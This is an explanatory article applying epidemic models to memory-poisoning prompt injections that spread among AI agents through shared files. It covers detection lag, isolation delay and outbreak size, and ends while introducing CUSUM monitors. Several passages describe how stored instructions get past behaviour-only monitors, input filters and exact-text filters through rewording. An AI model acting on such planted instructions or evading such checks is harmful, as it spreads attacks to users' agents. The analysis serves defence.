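# Detection lag and the timing of quarantine in networks of AI agents

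## What detection lag is and how it is measured in a network of agents

Detection lag is the time between an AI agent's infection and its recognition by a person or monitoring program. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks for a user, such as reading files, operating other software and writing documents. Many agents also have a persistent memory that keeps notes from one session to the next, and a misleading document can plant a harmful instruction there. An agent counts as infected once its memory or configuration holds instructions that it can pass on to other agents. The vocabulary comes from medicine by way of computer security, where researchers have long treated worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) as a kind of epidemic.

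The obvious remedy is to cut the infected agent off, which helps more the sooner it happens. An agent disconnected within an hour may have infected no others, while one left running for a month may have spread the infection through half the company. Nobody can simply look up how long an infection went unrecognised, because its only trace may be an extra line in a file of notes.

### One infection in a small office

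An office might have ten people, each with a personal AI assistant that has its own private memory. The assistants never exchange messages, but a malicious instruction can still spread through the files their users share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traces this route in simulated workplaces. An assistant reads a poisoned file, keeps the instruction in memory and later reproduces it in a new file, which a second assistant reads. The invented dates below show how this might happen to Ana's assistant.

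| Day | What happens | Name of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana's assistant reads a poisoned document and stores the instruction | Infection |
| 2 | It writes a report that contains the instruction; Ana puts the report in a shared folder | End of the latent period |
| 3 | Ben's assistant reads the report and stores the instruction | First transmission |
| 5 | Chloe's assistant does the same | Second transmission |
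| 6 | An administrator finds the odd entry in the memory of Ana's assistant | Detection |
| 7 | The administrator disconnects Ana's assistant | Isolation |
| 9 | Dev's assistant reads the report, which is still in the folder | Third transmission |

The latent period, the time between an agent's infection and its first chance to infect another, is two days here. If the administrator had acted within those two days, the infection would have stopped with Ana's assistant. The detection lag is six days and the response time, from recognition to disconnection, is one day, which gives an isolation delay of seven days. If the administrator had also disconnected Ben's and Chloe's assistants on day 7, merely because they had opened the report, that would have been quarantine, which covers suspected agents as well as those known to be infected.

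Doctors distinguish the latent period, which runs from infection until the patient becomes infectious, from the incubation period, which runs from infection to the first symptoms. *An Overview of the 2009 A(H1N1) Pandemic in Europe* gives both definitions and notes that writers on influenza use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters for agents, whose nearest equivalent to a symptom is visible misbehaviour. Ana's assistant may write a good report that contains the instruction well before it does anything a colleague would find strange.

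### Putting a date on an infection

Everything in the table depends on day 0, the date an administrator is least likely to have. *Share-Borne AI Virus* could recover it in simulated workplaces by using a language model to label snapshots of every memory. The paper dates each infection to the first time step at which an agent either saved the attacker's goal or wrote a file that carried it. It identifies the source as the last file the agent had read before then that came from an infected agent or from the attacker. This is a guess from timing, though apparently a good one. Of the 24 links for which there was a verdict on the file itself, 23 ran through an infected file.

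An ordinary office has no such snapshots, and epidemiologists face a similar problem. *Meta-analysis of the severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 serial intervals* calls transmission events "fundamentally hidden" and treats the delay from infection to diagnosis as a quantity that researchers must estimate separately. For an agent, somebody has to trace the suspicious entry back to the file it came from and find out which day the agent read it.

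It is also not always clear what counts as the infection to be dated, because an agent may store only part of what it read. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for poisoned agent memories, classifies what it finds after the first write as an exact copy, a reworded copy that keeps the meaning, a fragment or nothing. *Share-Borne AI Virus* distinguishes a "goal infection", in which an agent holds the attacker's aim, from a "full infection", in which it also holds enough of the instruction to pass it on. An alarm that responds to the aim alone will therefore catch some agents that could not have infected others.

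The average detection lag measured in the middle of an outbreak is too low because the short lags have already ended while the long ones are still running. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, describe the same bias early in an outbreak for the time between one infection and the next. On day 6, the administrator knows only the lag for Ana's assistant, because the lags for Ben's and Chloe's are still growing. An agent whose infection nobody ever notices is never included in the average.

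### What memory does to the timing

If an agent has no persistent memory, a poisoned document can usually do harm only while the agent is working with it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misstates a user's wishes about invoices. An agent without memory may send one invoice to the wrong address, but one that stores the false preference may send every later invoice there, long after the email has left its context.

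*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages of such an attack: the system writes the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it. Any amount of time can pass between the first two stages, because the system retrieves the memory only when it seems relevant to a request. In the office, Ana's assistant becomes dangerous to others only when Ana asks for a document. If she asks for none for three weeks, the latent period lasts three weeks, and a monitor that watches only the assistant's behaviour has nothing to find. A monitor that checks incoming documents also misses the attack after the first session, since the instruction now comes from the assistant's own notes. In some systems the write itself can be delayed, because a separate program reviews the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. A defence that works only during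 the conversation misses that write.

The stored instruction does not seem to fade by itself. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found no measurable decay across 1,473 infected agents at any interval up to 15 time steps. The main test runs lasted only ten to twenty steps, so this is poor evidence about what happens over months, and Yang and colleagues found that the later effects of poisoning differ substantially among five memory systems. Still, it would be unwise to count on an agent to stop being infectious on its own, as a person with influenza does, so the isolation delay is the main limit on how long it can infect others.

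Yang and colleagues distinguish the persistence of the original entry from its propagation into other entries, which happens when the agent acts on the instruction and then stores a record of what it did. Deleting the original may leave a later copy in place, and an administrator who finds only the later copy may date the infection too late and underestimate the lag.

Copies in shared files remain even after the agent is removed, which is how Dev's assistant becomes infected two days after Ana's is isolated. In one simulated workplace of 30 agents, a single file directly infected 14 of them over 41 time steps. In another, a chain of infections paused for 23 steps and then resumed because its files were still in circulation. These cases are extreme, and an infected file typically reached the next agent about three steps after it was written. But they show that disconnecting an agent stops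 it from writing new infected files without removing the old ones. For the office, the date someone deletes the report therefore matters as much as the date in the isolation row.

### States, R and the generation interval

Epidemic models sort a population into states and count the movement between them. A susceptible agent does not hold the instruction but would become infected if exposed to it. An infected agent holds the instruction, even if it has not yet had a chance to spread it. An isolated agent can no longer reach others, and a recovered agent no longer holds the instruction.

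Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply such a scheme to working sessions of agents, although they did not observe an outbreak that passed through several agents in turn. They count a session as recovered when somebody has quarantined or reset it. Isolation and recovery are better kept separate when timing matters, because a disconnected agent may still hold the instruction and will be dangerous again if somebody reconnects it without cleaning it. Recovery in their scheme brings no lasting immunity, which fits agents well, because a reset session can become susceptible again. If the administrator wipes the memory of Ana's assistant and Ana then opens the old report, the assistant can be back where it was on day 0.

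The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects. With an R of 2, the number of new infections doubles at each step of the chain, and with an R of one half it halves until the chain dies out. R0 is the value of R when there is no isolation and nearly every agent is susceptible. R falls as clean agents run out and when isolation comes sooner. The threshold delay is the isolation delay at which R equals exactly 1, and beyond it a large outbreak becomes possible.

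R is easy to miscalculate from a finished outbreak. Suppose Ben's assistant infects one more, Elif's, and the outbreak ends there. Five assistants have been infected, and between them they have infected four, an average of 0.8. Any finished outbreak that started with one agent gives an average just under 1, because every infected agent except the first has exactly one source. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore reports R separately for agents infected early in a run, when most of the others were still clean.

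The final size is the share of all agents ever infected by the end, including those since cleaned. For the office it is five out of ten, or 50%, even if no assistant still holds the instruction on the last day.

The generation interval is the time between an agent's own infection and the infections it causes, which R does not measure. Ana's assistant has three generation intervals, of three, five and nine days. With an R of 2, the third generation has eight members whether each generation takes an hour or a week, but it arrives after three hours in the first case and three weeks in the second. An isolation delay of one day would be far too late against the fast infection and well in time against the slow one. A detection lag is therefore long or short only relative to the generation interval. This comparison is difficult to make for agents because the best figures come from simulations. *Share-Borne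 AI Virus* reports a median interval of ten scheduled steps, which mainly reflects how often the schedule gave each agent a turn and does not convert into hours.

### Two clocks

The isolation delay in the table applies to a single agent. Ben's assistant has its own delay, starting on day 3, and Chloe's has one starting on day 5. A second kind of delay starts only once, at the first infection anywhere in the network, and ends when a response protects the whole network. The two are easy to confuse because people describe both as the time it took to react.

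A reported delay of three days could mean the time from the start of an outbreak to a network-wide filter, or the time from each assistant's infection to its isolation, and the outcomes can differ greatly. Suppose one assistant in a network of a thousand is infected, and each infected assistant infects one clean assistant a day, beginning the day after its own infection. After three days, eight assistants are infected. If the administrators then switch on a filter that keeps the instruction out of every memory, the outbreak ends at eight. If they instead cut off each assistant three days after its own infection, just after it has infected its third victim, R is 3 and the outbreak continues, reaching 15 infected by day 4, 28 by day 5 and 177 by day 8. With no isolation at all, 256 would be infected by day 8.

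Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, measured the same gap in simulations of Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 computers in July 2001. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, spread the news to every participant and activate the defence. When the defence blocked infected machines by address, they counted reaction time separately from each machine's infection, and it had to be under 20 minutes to keep the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. Filtering out the worm's content everywhere achieved the same result with any reaction time under two hours, counted from the first infection. With a two-hour delay, blocking by address let the worm reach all vulnerable machines within the day.

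The error can also go the other way. If the first problem the administrator noticed had been in Chloe's assistant, on day 6, that assistant's detection lag would have been one day, an excellent result, even though the network-wide clock had already been running for six days.

A response that protects everyone also has to recognise the infection wherever it appears. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changes its content with each copy, filtering could need a new description for every machine and would then work no better than blocking machines one at a time. Language models routinely reword text. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 68% of the files that infected agents wrote carried the instruction in some form, and 55% carried it word for word, so a filter that looked only for the exact text would have missed about a fifth of the carriers. Each reworded version that gets past the filter has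 to be detected separately, with a new delay.

Records of real break-ins mostly give dwell time, the time from an intruder's first entry into an organisation to the first detection. Dwell time is therefore measured on the network-wide clock, and it excludes the response. If an organisation has a dwell time of ten days, one agent may have been infected for all ten days at detection and another for only ten minutes.

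## How the isolation delay sets the size of an outbreak

The longer an infected agent stays in circulation, the more agents it can infect. Epidemiologists have had the mathematics for this since 1927, when Kermack and McKendrick published a general model of epidemics. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme, 2025) calls that model the highlight of the field. Applied to agents, the mathematics gives the threshold delay and the share of the network that an outbreak reaches if isolation comes later.

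### The threshold delay

Suppose an infected agent infects others at a steady rate b for as long as it circulates, and somebody isolates it a time T after its own infection. While nearly all the other agents are still clean, it infects bT of them on average:

R = bT

The threshold delay, at which R equals 1, is therefore 1/b. If b is 0.2 per hour, an infected agent infects one other every 5 hours on average, so the threshold is 5 hours. An agent that circulates for 4 hours infects an average of 0.8 others, and one that circulates for 10 hours infects two. The rate of 0.2 is only an illustration. If agents infected each other ten times as fast, all the delays here and below would be ten times shorter.

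With no isolation, the number of infected agents grows as exp(bt) and doubles every 0.69/b hours, or about every three and a half hours in the example. The threshold delay is therefore about 1.44 doubling times, so an administrator who can observe the doubling time, as is often possible, can estimate the threshold without knowing b. This rule works only before anyone has begun to contain the outbreak. If a team is already isolating every agent after 6 hours, the number of infected agents doubles about every 11 hours, and multiplying by 1.44 would give a threshold of 16 hours, more than three times the true one.

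A latent period gives the administrators more time. If an agent cannot infect anyone for the first L hours, then R = b(T − L) and the threshold becomes L + 1/b. A latent period of 2 hours raises the threshold from 5 hours to 7. The outbreak also grows more slowly, doubling every 4.7 hours, so the new threshold is about 1.5 doubling times. The extra two hours help only if somebody can recognise the infection during them. A monitor that reacts to what an agent does to others cannot detect the infection until the latent period ends, which still leaves only 5 hours.

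Lowering b lengthens the threshold in proportion. If the administrators slowed the exchange of files so that infections happened half as often, the threshold would double to 10 hours. If 40% of the agents could not store the instruction, 60% of the attempts would succeed, and the threshold would be 8.3 hours.

Diekmann and colleagues define R0 as an individual's infectiousness added up over all the time since its infection, so the rate need not be steady. An infected office assistant that does nothing overnight adds nothing to the total in those hours. A sixteen-hour delay from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. may therefore do less harm than a three-hour delay in the middle of a working day, and a threshold of 5 hours means five hours of ordinary activity.

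### From the delay to the number of infected agents

When R is below 1, each generation of an outbreak is smaller on average than the one before. The first agent infects an average of R others, those infect R² between them, and so on, so the average outbreak size, counting the first agent, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). With a delay of 4 hours, R is 0.8 and the average outbreak has 5 agents. The average rises quickly as R approaches 1, to 10 agents at 4.5 hours and 50 at 4.9 hours.

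Few outbreaks are close to the average size. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) derives the exact distribution of outbreak sizes when everyone is infectious for the same length of time. With a delay of 4 hours, the first agent infects no others in 45% of outbreaks, and about three quarters of outbreaks end with four agents or fewer. About one in twenty exceeds 20 agents, so a cluster of 25 infected agents does not prove that the isolation delay is over the threshold.

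When R is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of clean agents. The share of the network that it infects in the end, z, then follows from a simple consistency argument, which *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) gives in words as well as equations. Suppose each infected agent makes R attempts to infect others, spread at random over the network. If a share z of all agents makes such attempts, the average agent is the target of Rz of them. The chance of escaping every one is exp(−Rz), and this must equal the share that did escape, 1 − z. So:

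z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

With a delay of 10 hours, R is 2. If 80% of the agents become infected, the average agent faces 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 attempts, and the fraction that escapes infection is exp(−1.6), or about 0.20. This matches the 20% left uninfected, so z is about 0.8. The equation has no simple solution for z, but trial and error finds it quickly.

| Isolation delay | R | Doubling time | Agents infected from a single first case |
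|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.8 | The outbreak shrinks | 5 agents on average |
| 5 hours | 1.0 | No steady growth | Threshold |
| 5.5 hours | 1.1 | 20 hours | 18% of the network, if the outbreak takes off |
| 6 hours | 1.2 | 11 hours | 31% |
| 7.5 hours | 1.5 | 5.9 hours | 58% |
| 10 hours | 2.0 | 4.3 hours | 80% |
| 15 hours | 3.0 | 3.7 hours | 94% |

The curve is steepest just past the threshold, where each extra three minutes of delay adds nearly 2% of the network to the outbreak. So the value of a faster response depends heavily on the starting delay. A team that cuts its delay from 10 hours to 7.5 still loses more than half of its agents in a large outbreak. If it cuts the delay again, to 5 hours, it no longer has large outbreaks. But an outbreak just past the threshold grows slowly. With a delay of 5.5 hours, it takes most of a day to double, which leaves time for another remedy,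 such as a filter that protects every agent at once.

An outbreak also keeps reaching new agents after it starts to decline. With a delay of 10 hours, each infected agent infects fewer than one other once half the network has been infected, because half of its attempts then fall on agents that have already had the infection. But many infected agents are still circulating at that point, and they raise the share of the network that has been infected from 50% to 80%.

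The equation fitted at least one real outbreak among people. Pereira (2025), in *Epidemics models in Networks*, applies it to a 1978 influenza epidemic in a boarding school, where 19 of 763 boys escaped infection. From those 19, he estimates a reproduction number of about 3.8, which implies a peak of 293 boys ill at once. The school recorded 296. An estimate from the epidemic's early growth was less accurate, giving 3.2 and a peak of 247. The school is a very favourable case because the boys all lived together, but the method is still useful for agents. After an outbreak, the share of agents that escaped gives an estimate of R even if nobody knows which agent infected which.

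The final size of an outbreak depends on R and, with random mixing, on little else. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) states that this result requires each infection to reach a randomly chosen member of the population and everyone to be equally susceptible. An office whose assistants share files mostly within small teams does not meet the first condition.

### Missed agents and imperfect isolation

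So far every infected agent has left circulation after the delay T. In practice some escape notice altogether, and isolation does not always stop an agent from infecting others. Three quantities describe the shortfall:

- p is the share of infected agents that somebody detects.
- e is the effectiveness of isolation, meaning the share of an agent's remaining transmission that it prevents.
- F(T) is the share of an agent's transmission that would happen before time T if nobody intervened.

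Without any isolation, an infected agent infects R0 others. Isolation comes too late for the share F(T) and can act only on the remaining 1 − F(T). It does so for a share p of the agents and with effectiveness e, which gives:

R = R0[1 − pe(1 − F(T))]

Epidemiologists use the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, a quantity closely related to F(T), to judge whether isolating patients can control a disease.

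R0 is finite only if something other than isolation eventually ends each infection. Suppose that routine maintenance wipes each infected agent's memory 15 hours after its infection and that the agent cannot catch the same instruction again. With b at 0.2 per hour, R0 is 3. If the administrators detect every infected agent and isolation is fully effective, R stays below 1 as long as F(T) is below 0.33. The threshold is therefore a third of 15 hours, or 5 hours, the same as before. If they miss a fifth of the infected agents, F(T) must stay below 0.17, which halves the threshold to 2.5 hours.

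Faster isolation can reduce R only so far. If isolation were instantaneous, F(T) would be zero and R would be R0(1 − pe). With an R0 of 3, pe must exceed two thirds for R to fall below 1, so a team that finds 60% of infected agents cannot contain the outbreak by isolation, however quickly it acts.

Leftover files, such as the report that infected Dev's assistant, reduce e. If a fifth of the transmission that isolation should have prevented still happens through such files, e is 0.8, and the effect on the threshold is the same as missing a fifth of the agents. The detected fraction and e multiply, so detecting 80% of the agents with an e of 0.8 gives 0.64. This is just below the required two thirds, so even an instant response would fail.

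Young, Ruschel and colleagues (2019), in *Consequences of delays and imperfect implementation of isolation in epidemic control*, reached a matching condition by a different route. In their model an infected host first incubates the disease and then becomes infectious. It recovers by itself at a constant rate γ, and if it is still infectious after a time τ, the authorities isolate it with probability p. They wrote this as a system of delay differential equations, in which the rate of change now depends on the state of the epidemic some time ago. Then they asked when a small outbreak dies away. It does so if

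r[1 − p exp(−γτ)] < 1

where r is the reproduction number without isolation. This is the missed-cases formula with particular choices for its parts. Isolation in the model is perfect, so e is 1. When hosts recover at a constant rate, the share still infectious after τ is exp(−γτ), and the same share of all transmission is still to come. So 1 − F(τ) is exp(−γτ), and the two conditions agree.

Young and colleagues derive a critical delay of (1/γ)ln(p/p_c), where 1/γ is the average time until recovery, p is the share of infected hosts that the authorities isolate, and p_c, equal to 1 − 1/r, is the smallest share they must isolate. For agents with an r of 3 and an average recovery time of 15 hours, the critical delay is 6.1 hours with perfect detection and 2.7 hours if a fifth of the agents go unnoticed. These are slightly longer than the 5 and 2.5 hours above because some agents now recover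 before anyone isolates them. The delay starts when a host becomes infectious, so any latent period adds to the time available. In simulations with an r of 2.5 and an average recovery time of 12 days, the predicted limit of about 6.1 days separated outbreaks that died out from those that persisted, whatever the incubation period or the length of isolation.

The figures for human diseases show how much missed cases can shorten the time available for isolation. Whooping cough has an r of 4.75, so the authorities must isolate at least 79% of patients. If they find only 80%, they have less than one day to isolate each one, even though patients in the data remain infectious for an average of 68.5 days.

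The stored instruction showed no measurable decay in the simulated workplaces of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, so a missed agent could keep infecting others for a long time. At 0.2 infections per hour, it would infect 48 others in ten days. Missing one infected agent in 48 would be enough to bring R to 1, even if administrators isolated all the others at the moment of infection. For a persistent infection, finding the last few per cent of infected agents may do more to limit an outbreak than isolating the rest sooner.

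### Mean and median delay

All these thresholds depend on the average time agents circulate before isolation, a memory wipe or recovery removes them. R is b multiplied by that average. If isolation is fully effective and there is no latent period, R reaches 1 when the average is 1/b, or 5 hours when b is 0.2 per hour. For example, if a fifth of agents are missed and circulate for 15 hours while the rest circulate for 2.5, the average is 5 hours.

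The average delay that determines R is the mean. Security teams often report the median instead, which can be low even when an outbreak is out of control. Suppose the administrators isolate 60% of infected agents after 2 hours and 40% after 20 hours. The median delay is 2 hours, well under the threshold, but the mean is 9.2 hours, so R is 1.84 and a large outbreak reaches about 75% of the network. If they had isolated every agent after 2 hours, R would have been 0.4 and the average outbreak would have included fewer than two agents.

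The slow 40% of cases cause 87% of the infections in this example. Halving the delay for the fast group would lower R only from 1.84 to 1.72. To get R below 1 without changing either delay, the administrators would have to reduce the slow group to less than a sixth of all cases.

*Epidemic modelling* (Britton and Lindenstrand, 2008) shows that R0 in a randomly mixing population depends only on the mean infectious period and not on how much that period varies. In *Dynamical SPQEIR model assesses the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2021), isolation happens at a constant rate η, so R is β/(γ + η), where β is the transmission rate and γ is the rate of recovery without isolation. If γ is zero, R is the transmission rate times the mean delay, 1/η.

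The mean delay is harder to measure than the median because a few very long delays can dominate it, and in the middle of an outbreak the longest delays have not ended yet. An administrator who has isolated more than half of the infected agents may already know the median exactly but still be unable to estimate the mean.

### When chance ends an outbreak

An R above 1 makes a large outbreak possible, but the outbreak can still die out by chance if the first infected agent infects nobody, or infects only a few agents that infect nobody else. How often this happens depends on how the isolation delays vary, although R does not depend on that variation.

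If every agent has the same delay, the number of others each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for events that occur at random at a steady rate. If the delays are exponentially distributed, meaning that an infected agent has the same chance of being caught in the next hour however long it has been circulating, the number follows a geometric distribution. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* sets out both cases. An agent is more likely to infect nobody if the delay is exponential: with a mean delay of 6 hours, the probability is 45%, compared with 30% if the delay is fixed. Vergu, Busson and Ezanno (2010), in *Impact of the Infection Period Distribution on the Epidemic Spread*, found that this pattern usually holds in two linked populations too.

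An outbreak stays small only if every chain that the first agent starts dies out. For a fixed delay, this condition gives the same equation as the one for the final size, so the chance of a large outbreak happens to equal the share of agents it would infect. For exponential delays, the chance is 1 − 1/R.

| Mean isolation delay | R | Chance of a large outbreak, fixed delay | Chance of a large outbreak, exponential delays |
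|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 hours | 1.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 6 hours | 1.2 | 31% | 17% |
| 7.5 hours | 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 10 hours | 2.0 | 80% | 50% |
| 15 hours | 3.0 | 94% | 67% |

Variable delays make a large outbreak less likely, but with random mixing they do not make it smaller once it happens. With the mixture of 2-hour and 20-hour delays, an outbreak that starts with one agent takes off about 42% of the time, compared with 75% if every agent had the mean delay of 9.2 hours. In both cases, an outbreak that takes off infects about 75% of the network.

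With exponential delays averaging 6 hours, five out of six single infections die out without causing a large outbreak. A security team might get lucky with three or four incidents and wrongly conclude that six hours is fast enough. Over five separate incidents, the chance of at least one large outbreak is 60%. The chance is the same if five agents read the same malicious document on one morning, because each of them starts its own chains of infection. Britton and Lindenstrand show that variation in delays matters little when an outbreak begins with many infections.

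Variation in the isolation delay also affects how fast an outbreak grows. With an R of 1.2 and an infection rate of 0.2 per hour, the outbreak doubles every 11 hours if all delays are 6 hours and every 21 hours if they are exponentially distributed with the same mean. Britton and Lindenstrand conclude that estimating R from early growth requires knowing the distributions of the latent and infectious periods. A slow start among agents is therefore weak evidence that the isolation delay is close to the threshold.

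### Contact networks

Random mixing describes most organisations poorly. An assistant in the accounts department may exchange files with the same five others every day and never with the rest. *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) replaces random mixing with a fixed network of contacts. In its model, an infected individual infects a given contact at a rate, here called c, for as long as it remains infectious. The probability that it infects that contact within a time T is 1 − exp(−cT). Unlike bT, this cannot exceed 1, because an agent can infect the same contact only once.

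Suppose that every agent has five contacts and infects each at a rate of 0.04 per hour. The total rate is 0.2 per hour, as before, but the threshold rises from 5 hours to about 7.2. One of the five contacts is the agent that passed the infection on, so only four are left to infect, and some later attempts reach contacts that are already infected. An outbreak grows only if each of the four has a more than 25% chance of becoming infected.

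The picture changes if contacts are unequal. An infection tends to reach well-connected agents early, because more paths lead to them, and they then have more contacts to infect. Newman's threshold depends on both the mean number of contacts, ⟨k⟩, and the mean of its square, ⟨k²⟩. The probability of infecting a contact has to stay below

⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

If the mean number of contacts is still 5 but the mean square is 100 instead of 25, this limit is 5/95, or about 5%. An infected agent exceeds it after about 1.4 hours. A network in which one agent in twenty has 43 contacts and the others have three nearly matches these figures. The agents with 43 contacts might be assistants that write reports for a whole company.

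Hubs mainly shorten the time available to prevent a large outbreak. With an isolation delay of 5 hours, the average outbreak in the equal network infects about four agents, while the network with hubs can have a large outbreak that reaches about 30% of all agents. With longer delays, large outbreaks infect a greater share of the equal network. At 10 hours, they infect about 63% of its agents and 54% of those in the network with hubs, where many agents with only three contacts escape infection.

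Newman's method allows the isolation delay to differ between agents with many contacts and agents with few. If administrators isolate infected hubs within one hour, they can take about 7.4 hours to isolate infected agents with three contacts and still keep the outbreak below the threshold. With a single limit for all agents, they would have to isolate every infected agent within about 1.3 hours.

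Newman tested his equations by simulating thousands of outbreaks on networks of 100,000 individuals. For one network, the equations predicted that large outbreaks would begin at a transmission probability of 0.329, which matched the simulations. A random-mixing model with the same average number of transmissions gave a threshold of 0.558. An administrator relying on that model would have thought the network safe at probabilities between the two, where large outbreaks were already possible.

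Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, found that Newman's threshold and final size are correct, but his probability of a large outbreak is wrong when infectious periods vary. They give the example of individuals with two contacts each. Suppose administrators isolate half of the infected agents immediately, while the other half stay connected long enough to infect both contacts. The first agent then infects nobody half the time. Newman's method gives a quarter because it treats the two infections as independent, when both depend on whether the agent is isolated immediately.

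On a contact network, the size of an outbreak also depends on how the delays vary around their mean. *Compact pairwise models for epidemics with multiple infectious stages* (2016) finds that a tighter distribution of infectious periods with the same mean produces a larger epidemic. An agent that circulates for 20 hours runs out of new contacts, so it causes fewer infections in its last hours than in its first. In the equal network with 5 contacts, the mixture of 2- and 20-hour delays leads to a final size of about 19%, while a fixed delay of 9.2 hours leads to 52%. The mean therefore overstates the danger of a few long delays when each agent has few contacts. The median still understates it badly, since a 2-hour delay for every agent would be far below the threshold.

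Contacts also overlap, as when three assistants all share files with one another. *Properties of highly clustered networks* reports that such clustering lowers the threshold, because an infection can reach the same individual by several routes, but also reduces the total number infected. In a company divided into tight teams, infections may therefore take hold at delays that would be safe under random mixing, but each outbreak may reach fewer agents.

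### Agents that return to service

The final-size equation counts each agent once, as if infection made it immune, but a cleaned and reconnected agent may be as susceptible as before.

Pereira describes the standard model in which individuals become susceptible again when they recover, and notes that it fits computer viruses. The threshold stays the same, because the early growth of an outbreak does not depend on what happens to agents after isolation. With b at 0.2 per hour, infection still dies out if the mean delay is below 5 hours. Above that, because recovered agents can be reinfected, the outbreak settles at a level where new infections balance isolations, with a share of 1 − 1/R of the agents infected at any moment. That share is 17% for a delay of 6 hours, 33% for 7.5 hours and 50% for 10 hours.

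These percentages describe a permanent level of infection, although they look milder than the final sizes in the earlier table. In a network of 1,000 agents with a delay of 6 hours, about 167 are infected at any time. The administrators may be following their plan exactly as they isolate, clean and reconnect about 28 agents every hour, or roughly 670 a day, but the average clean agent catches the infection again after 30 hours.

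Temporary protection produces something in between. Young and colleagues simulated an infection with temporary immunity and an isolation delay twice the critical value. The infection came back in waves that shrank towards a steady level, and the first wave was far larger than that level. Agents might follow this pattern if a filter blocked one wording of an instruction until a reworded version got past it.

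Keeping agents out of service for longer lowers the infected share but does not raise the share that is clean and working. If the delay is 10 hours and the administrators hold each agent for another 10 hours before reconnecting it, the infected share falls from 50% to 25%. Another 25% of the agents are in isolation, so the clean, working share is still 50%. That share stays at 1/R however long the administrators hold the agents. To raise it, they have to isolate infected agents sooner, slow the spread of infection, or make sure that a cleaned agent cannot catch the same instruction again.

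## How late the first alarm comes and what earlier alarms cost

The isolation delay depends partly on chance, because someone has to notice an infected agent before it can be isolated. The first detection anywhere in the network is also the first opportunity to warn the rest, so a network-wide response has to deal with however many agents are infected by then.

### The number infected at the first alarm

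Suppose each infected agent infects others at a rate b, and somebody notices it at a rate d. While n agents are infected, new infections happen at a rate bn and detections at a rate dn. The n cancels out, so the next event is a detection with probability d/(b + d), however large the outbreak has become. The expected number of infected agents at the first alarm, counting the first one, is

1 + b/d

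With b at 0.2 per hour, as before, and d at 0.01 per hour, this comes to 21 agents. At that d, a single infected agent would go unnoticed for 100 hours on average, twenty times the threshold delay, so cutting off agents one at a time as people noticed them would leave R at 20. The first alarm comes much sooner, after about 15 hours on average, because by then there are many infected agents to notice. That alarm is of little use unless it leads to a network-wide response.

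The number of agents infected at the first alarm varies widely around its average of 21. In about 5% of outbreaks, somebody notices the first agent before it has infected any others. In half of outbreaks the number is 15 or fewer, but in one out of ten it is more than 47. Doubling d would cut the average to 11 but would bring the alarm forward by only about three hours.

The outbreak keeps growing while the administrators prepare their response. If they need another 10 hours to switch on a filter everywhere, the number of infected agents grows by a factor of exp(0.2 × 10), or about 7, to about 155. If a quick warning about the first case makes users immediately stop opening most shared files, and b halves as a result, the outbreak grows by a factor of only 2.7 in those 10 hours, to about 57. Without the warning, d would have to be three times as high for the same result.

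Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, proved a more general version of this result, in which infected individuals can also recover. The number still infectious at the first detection has a geometric distribution, whatever the distribution of infectious periods. Their proof treats the epidemic as a queue in which one server divides its time equally among all the customers. Arrivals represent infections, departures represent recoveries, and a catastrophe that strikes at a constant rate represents the first detection. If routine wipes cleaned each infected agent at a constant rate, after an average of 15 hours, about 15 agents would still be infected at the first alarm instead of 21, and 31% of outbreaks would die out before anybody noticed them.

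In their examples, one detection triggers a response for everyone. A farmer who finds a pig with swine fever has the whole herd culled, and a Dutch hospital that finds a patient with a resistant bacterium screens at least the whole ward. They also consider an epidemic in which the first detection makes doctors more alert and the public more careful, which speeds up detection and slows infection.

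The result assumes one initial case in a large, randomly mixing population, with constant rates of infection and detection throughout the infectious period. The basic model has no latent period. Adding one leaves the average at 21 if an agent can neither infect others nor be detected until its latent period ends, because infection and detection are then delayed equally.

A constant detection rate is the most doubtful assumption for agents. It implies that some infected agents are detected by chance within an hour or two, and the figure of 21 depends on these early detections. If each infection instead took exactly 100 hours to become noticeable, the outbreak would have time to double 29 times before the first alarm, enough to fill any real network. The calculation also treats every infected agent as a separate chance of detection. If all the agents run under the same monitor and it cannot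 recognise a particular instruction, a hundred infected agents may be no easier to notice than one.

An administrator who finds 21 infected agents cannot tell from that number how fast the infection is spreading. The expected number would be the same if b and d were both ten times lower, but the outbreak would then double every 35 hours instead of every 3.5. *Probabilistic Models for the (sub)Tree(s) of Life* (2016) describes how hospitals that screen everybody after the first detection can get some of the missing information from admission dates and lengths of stay. File histories and the dates on memory entries might provide similar information about agents.

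### The price of a faster detector

Making the monitor more sensitive raises d, but it also causes more false alarms, because clean agents sometimes do odd things too. Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. An agent's actions follow a different pattern once it is infected, and the monitor has to detect the change from the actions alone.

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised for quality control in factories. The monitor scores each action by the logarithm of how many times more likely an infected agent is to take it than a clean one. It adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

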